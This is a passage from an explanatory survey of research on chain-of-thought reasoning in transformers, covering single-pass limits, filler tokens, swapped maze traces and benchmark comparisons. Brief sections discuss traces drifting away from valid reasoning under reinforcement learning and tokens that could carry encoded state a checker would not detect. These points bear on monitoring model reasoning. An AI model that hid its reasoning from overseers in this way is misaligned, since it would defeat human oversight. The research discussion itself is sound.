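To tell these apart, the researchers changed the first move of a sequence and ran the network on the result. They then restored the original run's vectors at one layer, for all positions up to a certain point. If this brought back the original answer, the restored vectors still held information that the network needed at that layer. If the network handled one move per layer, the part of the sequence that no longer matters would grow by one position per layer. In the trained networks it grew exponentially, as expected if the stretches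 double in length.

The trained networks used merging, some with the odd-even shortcut and some without it. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step simulation, or of the fixed-depth method, even for three objects. The order of the training examples alone could determine which version a network learned. Networks with the shortcut first learned to answer the odd-even question for the whole length of the sequence, then learned the actual orders. Networks without it learned both together and generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

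Within a forward pass, these networks do not work like a person following the cups. The chains in He and colleagues' experiments resemble that process only because the training examples spelled out the order after every move.

The single-pass limit also shows that those chains compute serially. A four-layer network follows about 30 moves in one pass, but a network of the same size with a chain solves sequences of 128. The chain's later tokens almost certainly build on earlier ones, as the Depth theorem requires for long enough sequences. He and colleagues replaced, reordered or relabelled whole chains rather than changing a single product, so their results do not establish that each token builds on the one just before it.

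### Chains that skip steps

He and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 16 to 128 moves of A5 and varied how often the networks wrote down the running product. Networks that wrote every product reached 100% accuracy. Those that wrote only every second product, every fourth, and so on all stayed at chance, even though a four-layer network should not need to write every product if it can follow about 30 moves in one pass.

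He and colleagues take this as evidence that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input. But a chain with one token for every two moves in the question also grows with the input. Such a chain writes every second product, so each pass has to combine the last written product with two new moves. A fixed number of layers can do that for questions of any length, so the theorems allow such a chain to work, and four layers seem to be plenty.

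The difference appears to come from the training. He et al. describe dense supervision only for the networks without a chain, and one of their results suggests that the networks with shortened chains were trained without it. At 16 moves, their shortest chain is a single token, the answer, so the task is the same as answering in one pass. A four-layer network with dense supervision can easily handle 16 moves, but the network trained on the one-token chain stayed at chance.

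Further experiments support this explanation. Networks trained to predict only the final answer learned nothing on any of the four groups, not even how to add eight numbers on the 60-position dial. On S5, all eight runs with dense supervision learned to tell whether the total number of swaps was odd or even in sequences of 128 moves. When He and colleagues trained a network on the odd-even question alone, with a single target at the end of 16 to 64 moves, it answered between 48% and 50% correctly. Training for 120,000 steps, at least twelve times as long as usual for these lengths, did not help.

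A full chain splits the task into pieces small enough to learn separately. For A5, each new product depends on the previous product and one move, which gives 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations. If the chain skips every second product, each written product depends on the previous written one and two moves, which gives 216,000 combinations. A network could solve this larger problem by applying the one-move computation twice, but training has to find that solution without a target for the skipped product. This probably explains why the shortened chains failed, though He and colleagues did not test this explanation by adding the missing targets.

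Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, find a similar gap between theory and training across a wider range of tasks. They tested seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass, including the one based on TC0, against the performance of small trained networks and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. An "easy" prediction usually rests on hand-designed weights, as the chain-of-thought constructions do, or only on the lack of a known obstacle.

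A theory can also correctly predict that transformers will fail at a task but be wrong about the reason. Several of the theories predict that transformers will fail at parity because they cannot express the solution. Small transformers did fail at it in experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, but they could not even fit their training examples, which points to a problem with optimization.

### Learning with and without a chain

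Chains can also speed up learning on tasks that suit parallel computation. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer networks on facts about 1,000 invented entities, such as each one's height. The training data contained every individual fact, but its questions combining several facts covered only 90% of the entities. The test questions were about the other 10%, so a network could not answer them by recalling a similar question.

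One task was to name the tallest of three entities. Networks with a chain listed the three heights before giving the name. They answered 96% of the test questions correctly, compared with 91% for networks that answered directly. Pengmei and colleagues fitted a curve to each network's progress and recorded when accuracy reached half its eventual level. With the smallest training set, networks reached that point after about 16,000 training steps with a chain and 120,000 without. With the largest, they took 12,000 and 65,000 steps. A single pass can compare three numbers, so the chain's advantage here was in learning the task.

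The difference was larger when the networks had to sort three entities by an attribute. They scored 92% with a chain and 18% without, with proportional credit for partly correct orders. On questions that follow two relations in a row, such as finding the city where Alice's employer has its headquarters, the scores were 100% and 0%. The network without a chain did score 100% when the questions were about entities that had appeared in combined questions during training, so it had failed to extend the skill to new entities. That failure need not reflect a limit on depth, since two lookups should fit into 12 layers. Pengmei and colleagues instead say that in this case the chain expanded what the transformer could express.

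A chain did not always help. In another task, the networks had to find the one entity that met two conditions, and the chain listed all the entities that met each condition. In one version the networks wrote both lists perfectly for the new entities but named the right entity only 1% of the time. Checking two lists for a common entry is easy to do in parallel, and the chains contained everything needed to find the answer, but the networks did not learn to use them.

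During training, Pengmei and colleagues also tracked the gap between the share of questions answered correctly and the share in which both the answer and the whole chain were correct. In the comparison and sorting tasks, the gap was close to zero at first, widened in the middle of training and closed again towards the end. It was larger on harder tasks. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the networks find a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow the written procedure.

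The gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose Alice's height is 65, Bob's 72 and Chloe's 68, and the network writes 65, 72 and 60 before naming Bob as the tallest. The chain contains an error, but the answer still follows from it, so this example would add to the gap even if the network had relied entirely on what it wrote. In the sorting task, the answer score gave partial credit while the combined score did not, which widens the gap further. Pengmei and colleagues also report that the accuracy of the intermediate steps rose faster than that of the answers. Some networks may have used a shortcut for a time, but establishing that would require checking whether their answers agreed with the chains they wrote.

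### When training provably finds the steps

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent on examples with written chains learns a step-by-step solution. Each question gives a starting value and a list of moves, and the chain contains the value after every move. The theorem covers shuffles of five objects, so it guarantees that training can find a solution to a problem usually conjectured to be outside TC0.

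The proof also shows that when the trained network writes the next value, its attention concentrates on the latest value in the chain and the next move in the question. The worked example of the five cups uses the same two inputs. Attention maps of networks that the researchers trained on questions with five moves show the same pattern. So for this simple architecture, a proof and a measurement both show that training leads each token to build on the one before.

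How well the network handles longer questions depends on what the chain records. In the shell game, a chain could record the order of all five cups or only the position of the ball. If it records the full order, exactly one shuffle leads from any given order to any other. If it records only the ball's position, many shuffles could move the ball from place 2 to place 5. The theorem shows that the network can go far beyond its training length in the first case, but only by a constant factor in the second. In the second case, shuffles elsewhere in the question act as distractors, and the network's attention is less concentrated on the right one.

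The paper proves that self-training can overcome this limit. The network writes chains for questions somewhat longer than those it has mastered, then trains on its own output. Each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum in the paper's setting. The experiments agree with both results, using turns of a six-position dial for the favourable case and shuffles of five objects for the other.

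A chain that helps a network learn may later become unnecessary. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove this for a hard version of parity, in which the network must find the parity of a secret subset of its input bits. Earlier work had shown that if the subset is large and the final answer is the only target, gradient-based training with a realistic number of examples does little better than guessing. With a chain of intermediate results, even a one-layer transformer learns the task efficiently.

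Huang and colleagues start with the full chain and remove it in stages. If the secret subset has eight bits, the chain first gives the parity of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight bits. The first layer learns to combine two values. In the second stage, zeros replace the results for the four pairs, so the network has to compute them in its first layer for the second layer to use. In the third stage, only the final answer remains as a target, and the network produces it in a single pass through three layers. Each doubling of the subset requires one more layer and one more stage.

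The proof relies on a heavily simplified transformer with a fixed feed-forward function, a specially designed mask and attention that depends only on position. The trained network merges its inputs in pairs, as the fine-tuned language models did with shuffles. It can answer without a chain of thought, but it could not have learned the task from a realistic number of examples without one during training.

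## Training with filler tokens and meaningless traces

Filler tokens take the place of a chain of thought but record nothing. The zeros that replaced written results in the training Huang and colleagues studied are one example. If a model answers better after filler tokens such as a row of dots, the benefit cannot come from steps it wrote down.

### Dots in place of a chain

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on a problem called 3SUM. The network receives a list of short strings of digits and has to decide whether the list contains three strings whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, if the list is A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

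A chain for this problem can list the sum of each pair in a fixed order. A and B give 70, A and C give 27, and so on, until the chain records that B completes the pair C and D. Every entry depends only on the question, so a network could compute them all at the same time.

The networks had four layers and 34 million parameters. Half of their training examples contained this chain, and the other half had dots in its place. On lists of 12 strings, the trained networks answered every test question correctly after a row of dots. Networks trained to answer immediately got 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long. With only six strings, networks could learn the task with or without the dots.

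Pfau and colleagues then tested whether the network used the dots in its computation. They froze a trained network except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. On an easier version of the task, which a network can solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough.

Their second task was to count the pairs that add up to zero, but the digits were encoded, and only the last token of the question identified the code. Each position can use only its own token and earlier ones, so the positions before that last token could not decode the digits. Repeating the question afterwards gave the network new positions where it could decode them. The best networks scored 93.6% with this filler, 95.1% with a written chain of thought and 78.7% with neither.

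The networks learned to use filler dots on 3SUM only when the training data also spelled out a parallel solution. On lists of 14 strings, training with dots alone gave about 71% accuracy, no better than answering at once. Pfau and colleagues also tried a more natural kind of chain, which checks three strings one digit at a time and continues only if the previous digits added up to zero, so later entries depend on earlier ones. After training on a mixture of these chains and dots, eight of nine networks gained nothing from dots, and the ninth hardly needed them.

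These experiments do not prove that a network needs filler dots to solve 3SUM. In the comparison across list lengths, the networks that answered immediately were never trained on chains of thought, so they had less guidance. Pfau and colleagues mention a rough theoretical estimate that a network with 10 million parameters could handle lists of 10,000 strings without filler, though they consider this unrealistic.

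### Wider, but no deeper

When a model writes a real chain, each forward pass needs the token from the pass before. If the chain is just 100 dots, every token is known in advance, so the program can add them all to the question and process the whole text in one pass.

Each dot adds a column of vectors to that pass, so the network can do more work in parallel. In 3SUM, the network can use each dot to add up one pair in the first layer and compare the sum with the other strings in the next layer to see if a third completes it. The final position then combines the results to determine whether there was a match at any dot. Longer lists need more dots but the same number of stages.

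Adding dots doesn't change the number of layers, so the transformer is still a constant-depth circuit, and its size stays polynomial as long as the number of dots is polynomial. Dots therefore cannot take a transformer outside TC0. This holds even if the model writes the dots itself, because a token that is always a dot carries no result to the next forward pass. In the shell game, a thousand dots would give the network more helpers but no extra round of merging.

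Dots may still let a transformer solve more problems within TC0. A list of *n* strings contains roughly *n*³ groups of three, but an attention layer compares positions only in pairs. More generally, Pfau and colleagues argue that a transformer can determine whether some combination of *k* items exists by using about *n*ᵏ dots, one for each combination. Theorists conjecture that transformers can't solve some of these problems without filler, but they haven't proved it.

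### Pause tokens and filler in recent models

Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave language models a special pause token to process before answering. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that models that had pause tokens throughout pretraining improved on a range of benchmarks. Adding the tokens only during later training gave mixed results.

In tests cited by Pfau and colleagues, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler. Some recent models do benefit from it, although nobody trained them specifically to use it. Brauer and colleagues tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer. On short systems of equations, the filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek and from 18% to 36% for Kimi. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart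 died plus 93?", DeepSeek improved from 54% to 72%. Filler before the question had no effect, as expected if the extra positions must attend to the question to be useful.

Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also improved when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its usual chain, from 31% to 46% accuracy on the equations. But a large Qwen 3 model gained only a little on one task and nothing on addition. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had 13 models count to 100 before answering arithmetic questions. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus gained most, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain. Counting raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 98.5% to 100%.

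*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that adding spaces, line breaks or dashes to the prompt raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12 percentage points, mostly in smaller models. These tests rely heavily on recalled facts, so some of the gain may come from the changed prompt format.

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with a written chain inside DeepSeek V3. They looked for the equations' intermediate values by translating hidden vectors into the tokens they most resemble. Without filler, the values appeared one after another at the answer position, from lower layers to higher ones. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where it was written.

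This is what the theory suggests, since dots widen a single pass while written steps start new ones. But the result is an average from one task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim it proves that the two computations differ. They have firmer evidence that the model uses what it computes at the dots. For questions that add a number to a fact, they replaced the stored vectors at the dots with vectors from a question about another fact. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

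### Mazes with the wrong search traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks to write detailed, well-formed steps that belonged to a different problem. The task was to find a path from start to goal in a maze on a 30-by-30 grid.

The steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the number of steps taken from the start to the distance left to the goal, ignoring walls. It picks the open cell with the lowest total, closes it and opens its free neighbours, then repeats until it closes the goal. The trace has one entry for each cell opened or closed, giving the cell's coordinates, step count and distance to the goal. The path follows the trace.

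The networks had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. Some trained on 500,000 mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and others on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. For each type of maze, one network trained with the correct traces. Another trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with the trace of a different maze. Valmeekam and colleagues call these "swapped" traces.

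A program checked each trace by replaying it and keeping its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejected a trace if any operation was illegal, such as opening a wall cell or closing a cell that was never open. It also rejected traces that did not lead to the path the network gave.

The table shows the percentage of mazes for which each network found a correct path, though not necessarily the shortest. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the Drunkard's Walk produces open caves.

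| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

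The networks trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces, yet they did about as well as those trained on correct traces, or better. The differences were largest for networks trained on mazes with random walls, both on new mazes of that type and on caves. A second pair of networks with different starting weights gave a similar result on the caves, with 87.8% for swapped traces and 66.3% for correct ones.

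Valmeekam and colleagues also stress that networks trained on correct traces sometimes found the right path after an invalid trace. A single illegal step in a dead end invalidates a trace, even if the rest of it was useful. Such cases were rare on familiar loop-free mazes, where 97.7% of the correct paths followed a valid trace. The link between valid traces and correct paths was much weaker on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. On the hardest of these, a network found only 16.2% of the paths, and about half of its successes followed an invalid trace.

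Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not make the traces more reliable. The network trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces improved its accuracy on those mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is a small example of the drift that worries Korbak and colleagues. The network trained on swapped Wilson traces improved its accuracy on Wilson mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, still without writing a valid trace.

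Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty. Networks trained on Wilson mazes wrote longer traces for Wilson mazes that took A\* longer, but this relationship disappeared on grids with random walls. On 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, a network found only five paths and often kept writing until it reached the length limit. These results do not refute the prediction that chains must grow with serial work, because that prediction applies to models that succeed, and the number of operations in an A\* search is not the minimum number of serial steps.

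### How an irrelevant trace can help

The maze results show that training on a trace can help even if the trace is invalid. On Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. A long trace gives the network thousands of extra positions to compute in, as filler dots do. It also gives the network more to learn from, since predicting the trace may teach it how coordinates work and which cells are neighbours. Training a network with equally long rows of dots would have helped separate these explanations.

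Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. The model found 99.7% of the paths after training without traces, 98.0% with swapped traces and 100% with correct ones. On depth-first mazes, the figures were 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3%. The researchers present these results as support for their main result because the model found about 1% of the paths in either type before this training. But it did worse with swapped traces than without traces on four of the five maze types. Perhaps irrelevant traces mainly help a network learn the basics of a task, which a pretrained model can learn without them.

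Consistency in the training data seems to matter too. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller experiment, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. A network can learn to rely on traces that are always right or to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but a mixture makes both harder. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in prompting, where models answered correctly after seeing worked examples with invalid steps, as long as the examples had a coherent structure.

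The tokens may still carry state, meaning information that later passes need to continue the computation. If a network imitated the swapped data perfectly, its traces would contain no information about the maze and could only work as filler. But a real network might depart from the data and let details of the maze influence which irrelevant cells it lists. The program that checks traces against the rules of A\* would not detect this encoding. An experimenter could test for it by exchanging finished traces between mazes and checking whether the paths were still correct. The success of the networks trained on swapped traces also doesn't show how the networks trained on correct traces used them, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

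The experiment also does not show whether the mazes needed more serial work than one pass can do. All the mazes were the same size, so limits that concern growing inputs do not settle this. The networks also wrote each path one cell at a time and could read back the last cell before choosing the next, so even a network trained without traces could use its answer as a chain. But for a long, even shuffle of five cups, the answer can be a single token, so under the standard conjecture an irrelevant chain would leave any network at chance.

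### Reasoning, external state or neither

Some of the same researchers argue more broadly in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) that people should stop treating intermediate tokens as reasoning. Besides the maze results, they cite experiments in which models trained on incorrect steps answered questions better than models trained on correct ones, and a study in which seeing a model's trace made people more likely to accept wrong answers. They accept that a trace can have a readable meaning, but they think this may be accidental and that users should verify the answer rather than rely on the trace.

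The results with dots and swapped traces support part of this view, since both kinds of text can help without recording a readable step for the problem at hand. But they do not show that models never use readable steps. In the experiments by He and colleagues, for example, the networks depended on the running products they wrote.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of intermediate tokens as additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely. This description fits the dots, the swapped traces and the written cup orders equally well, so it doesn't explain why each of them helps. Kambhampati and colleagues also point out that when a model writes "aha", the input to the next pass differs only by that one token. Every step in the expressivity constructions also adds only one token, which is enough to pass on a result.

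Levy and colleagues instead treat the tokens as external state, which need not describe how earlier passes produced it. In their Catalan example, a program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second. A chain with missing steps can therefore still hold the state that later passes need. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite as evidence Dualformer, a model trained on A\* traces with some steps removed. They say the removal destroyed the traces' meaning, but a shortened trace may still contain useful state.

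The idea of external state fits the networks that follow shuffles, but it does not explain why identical dots help. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that every extra token adds a little computing capacity, whatever its content, and this is the more likely explanation. They also cite the maze experiments as evidence that a model can answer accurately after writing irrelevant text. But if the swapped traces really were independent of the maze, they were not a coded state either.

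The expressivity constructions fit Levy and colleagues' account. Suppose a designer shuffles the 120 labels in the five-cup example, so that the transformer writes A B C D E whenever the cups stand in the order C E D A B. If the lookup table uses the same new labels, every later step still works, and a final lookup can translate the answer back. A reader would see the wrong order at almost every step. The labels could also be English phrases such as "let me check that again", or abstract tokens outside ordinary language, like those *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses as a reasoning trace.

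The proof requires a different label for each order and the same code in every pass, but the labels don't have to be true when read as English. A list of orders copied from another shuffle would not work, because the same label would then stand for different orders on different occasions. Swapped traces are consistent only in their format.

Levy and colleagues, like Korbak and colleagues, suggest that pretraining on human text may keep models' use of words close to ordinary meaning. The small maze networks had no such pretraining, so experiments on them cannot measure how strong that tendency is.

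## Accuracy with and without a chain across kinds of task

A simple way to study chain of thought in pretrained language models is to ask a model the same questions twice, first telling it to answer immediately and then to think step by step. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison across a wide range of tasks.

### Gains by type of question

Sprague and colleagues began with other researchers' published results. Out of 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found 110 that tested the same model on the same data with and without a chain, which gave 1,218 comparisons. They left out models fine-tuned to write chains, methods that run the model several times, and models with access to tools. Where a paper tried several prompts, they used the best one with a chain and the best one without.

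On average, a chain raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues do not count this small rise as a success for chains, because writing a chain takes extra computation that could have been used to ask the question several times and combine the answers.

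They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, all dated from 2023 and 2024. All of them write a chain when the prompt asks for one, and none was a reasoning model. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. "Soft reasoning" covers questions that rely on common sense and ordinary language but take more than a simple inference, such as naming the culprit in a short murder mystery.

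| Type of question | Answering at once | With a chain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The average for mathematics combines widely different results. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions included in that average, every model scored between 18% and 28% with or without a chain, about the same as guessing. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the gain reached 66.9 points.

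Some of the gains on symbolic tasks may have little to do with reasoning. On one set of logic puzzles with three possible answers, Llama 2 7B got 8% right when it answered at once and 48% with a chain. Guessing would give about a third correct if the answers are evenly spread, so the model probably favoured a wrong answer or replied in an unusable form when it answered at once. The chain may mainly have corrected that problem.

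### The equals sign

The knowledge questions include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. A chain raised GPT-4o's MMLU score from 83.4% to 87.5%, and most other models also gained a few points. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Those with an equals sign accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. On the rest, accuracy was almost the same with and without a chain, and the researchers found no other feature that predicted when a chain would help.

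The division depends partly on the model's response. A genetics question with no equals sign would count as mathematical if the model used one to write out a ratio in its answer. The equals sign therefore marks the questions on which a model calculated, which may not be the ones that required calculation.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

A chain might help a model decide what to calculate or help it carry out the calculation. Sprague and colleagues tested these two effects separately on school word problems, the same problems with larger numbers, and two sets of logic puzzles.

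The model first wrote a formal plan, either a short Python program for the word problems or a set of logical formulas for the puzzles. For a question in which Courtney counted 48 people but overstated the number by 20%, the plan might include an instruction to divide 48 by 1.2, without giving the result. The researchers then compared three ways of getting from the plan to the answer. The model answered directly in the first and worked through the plan step by step in the second. In the third, a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover executed the plan.

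For many models and datasets, writing a plan and then answering directly produced less than half the gain that a chain did. Models generally needed to write out the plan's execution to do well, especially in mathematics. The external solvers did better than chains in most cases. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chains mainly help models carry out symbolic steps and track the results, and they call the chain "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers".

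In the expressivity constructions, too, the useful tokens are the ones that store results. A plan adds many tokens, and a network could use their positions to work out the answer in parallel. Yet accuracy with a plan stayed well below what the same models reached when they wrote down the intermediate values. This is some evidence against the idea that a chain helps only by giving the network more positions to compute in, as filler dots do. It doesn't rule out a benefit from the extra positions, since nobody had trained these models to use plans that way.

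In the experiments that compared models with external programs, the models made mistakes executing plans that a computer could run without error. This differs from the constructions in the proofs, where every step is exact.

### Symbolic tasks and serial tasks

Sprague and colleagues sorted tasks by whether they are symbolic, not by how serial they are, though these results seem to fit the prediction that chains help most on serial tasks. In their sense, a problem is symbolic if it can be stated in a natural and widely accepted formal system. "12 × 4" is symbolic by this definition, while a riddle about where on a river an upright cup would fill with water is not. Neither question requires a long series of steps.

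Many symbolic tasks suit parallel computation. Sprague and colleagues' survey of published results found that, outside the three leading categories, a chain produced the largest gain on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of difficult tasks. One of these tasks is to decide whether a list of directions leads back to the starting point, which Sprague and colleagues say relies heavily on counting steps. A single pass can count in principle, so the limit on what one pass can compute does not explain why a chain would help on this task.

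The same is true of school arithmetic, such as the problems in GSM8K, which take between two and eight steps. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are all in TC0, and doing eight such operations in sequence still takes only constant depth. A transformer with suitable weights and enough layers could therefore do the arithmetic in one pass. The tested models are much more accurate on these problems with a chain, but that does not show that the task requires one in the sense of the theorems.

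In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) nevertheless argues that serial depth explains the gains. Kurtulush tested two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B on five standard benchmarks. To keep the models from writing out their work in the condition without a chain, he or she limited most answers to 32 tokens, compared with 2,048 when the models could write a chain. As in the earlier work, chains added much more on mathematics, with gains of 54 to 68 points on two sets of problems, but at most 4.6 points on MMLU and a set of school science questions.

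Kurtulush also sorted the problems by length. The table shows the results of the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on GSM8K.

| Steps of calculation | Questions | Answering at once | With a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Accuracy fell sharply after three steps without a chain, but hardly changed with a chain. We would expect this if the model could do only about three steps of arithmetic in a single pass. But the model also failed almost half of the one-step problems when it answered without a chain, and a lack of depth is unlikely to explain why a 64-layer network fails at a single calculation.

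Kurtulush doesn't claim that a theorem implies this result. The theorem that inspired the study limits what a network with a given number of layers can do, but for these models it would apply only to prompts of more than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. Kurtulush assigns the mathematics problems to the hardest class within P, but we can infer little about eight-step questions from an asymptotic classification.

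Chain length is only loosely related to the number of steps. On competition problems from the MATH benchmark, the average chain grew from 558 tokens for problems with one equation to 839 for those with seven or more. The theory predicts that chains grow with serial work, but these grew by half while the number of equations rose at least sevenfold. Most of the text in the shorter chains must have been used for something other than storing one result per equation, such as restating the question and explaining the method.

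### Other explanations for the gains

Training text could produce the same pattern. People usually show their working when they solve a long problem, so the text contains many examples of a calculation continuing from the line before and few of an answer given immediately after the question. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) mentions a related hypothesis, that chains exploit the local structure of language. Text tends to discuss closely connected things together. One document may give a scientist's birthplace and another may name that town's river, while no document mentions the scientist and the river together. Writing down the town lets the model use both connections.

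Short steps are also easier to learn, and this was probably true for the small networks that tracked shuffles. Pretraining data probably includes nearly every sum of two small numbers, but only a tiny fraction of possible eight-step problems.

Writing down intermediate results may also keep small imprecisions from building up from one step to the next, as long as the written results are right. Midway through a pass, a hidden vector might represent a number imprecisely, as probably 40 but possibly 39, and later layers have to work with that uncertainty. If the model writes "40", the next pass starts from an exact value.

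Under all of these explanations, accuracy without a chain should fall as problems get longer, as it did in Kurtulush's experiment. Remembering answers from the training data does not explain the accuracy gap between answering at once and writing a chain. When Kurtulush repeated the test with different names and numbers in the problems, the gap stayed about as large, at between 60 and 65 points. Kurtulush accepts, however, that the design cannot separate the effect of writing down intermediate results from the effect of having more computation.

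### What models can do without a chain

The size of the gain also depends on how well a model answers without a chain, and newer models do this better. Sprague and colleagues found that, without a chain, Llama 2 7B solved 4.0% of the MATH problems and Llama 3.1 8B, released a year later, solved 13.8%. Llama 3.1 70B solved 22.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 39.4%. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, so extra depth can't explain the improvement between them, and the most likely cause is better training.

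Larger models from the same family also solve more problems without a chain. Kurtulush found that Qwen 2.5 7B, with 28 layers, solved 23.1% of the GSM8K problems this way, and that the 32B version, with 64 layers, solved 39.9%. The larger model might use its extra layers for more steps of arithmetic, but its wider layers and additional parameters could also help with each step.

This progress is hard to follow across studies because the scores depend on how researchers suppress the chain. Llama 3.1 8B solved 13.8% of the MATH problems in Sprague and colleagues' runs but 4.7% in Kurtulush's, which used a different selection of problems and a strict 64-token limit. A loose limit lets a model write a few steps before its answer, and even 32 tokens leave room for a short calculation. Reasoning models may also keep thinking when the prompt tells them to answer directly, according to the survey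 *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

Early chat models could already solve some multi-step problems without a chain. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested them on puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Chains helped the ChatGPT models avoid such mistakes, but the models still solved most of the puzzles when the prompt asked for the shortest possible answer without explanation.

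The filler experiments showed that by 2026, GPT-5.5 could do almost all four-digit multiplications without a chain or filler. People need many steps to do this on paper. If training continues to find parallel solutions like this, chains should help less over time on short arithmetic. In that case, the 2024 averages mainly reflect what those models had not learned to do in one pass, and only partly the limits of a single pass.

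Recalling two facts in a row also tests what a model can do in a single pass. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer by recalling the year, 1984, and then the host. It could also get the answer because her name appeared near "United States" in its training text, or by guessing a country that often hosts the Games. They removed questions in which the first item and the answer might have appeared together during training, to exclude such shortcuts.

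*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test. The researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no earlier text could have linked the question to the answer. Without a chain, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Two lookups should fit easily into one pass, so the failure probably comes from how the models store what they learn. To answer in one pass, the network has to find the first fact in its lower layers and the second in higher ones. If fine-tuning stores a new fact only in the lower layers, it isn't available in the higher layers, where the second lookup happens. Real facts appear in many contexts during pretraining and may be available at several depths. A written chain avoids the problem because the model can write down the first fact and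 start again from the bottom layer. This explanation is speculative, but it would also explain why the small networks of Pengmei and colleagues could follow two relations for new entities only with a chain.

A chain does not always improve accuracy on multi-step questions, though. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts. With a chain, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 73.5%, but Qwen 2 72B's fell from 69.0% to 56.3%.

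### Tasks that chains make harder

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they think in words. Liu and colleagues adapted six of these tasks to test whether a chain of thought also makes language models do worse.

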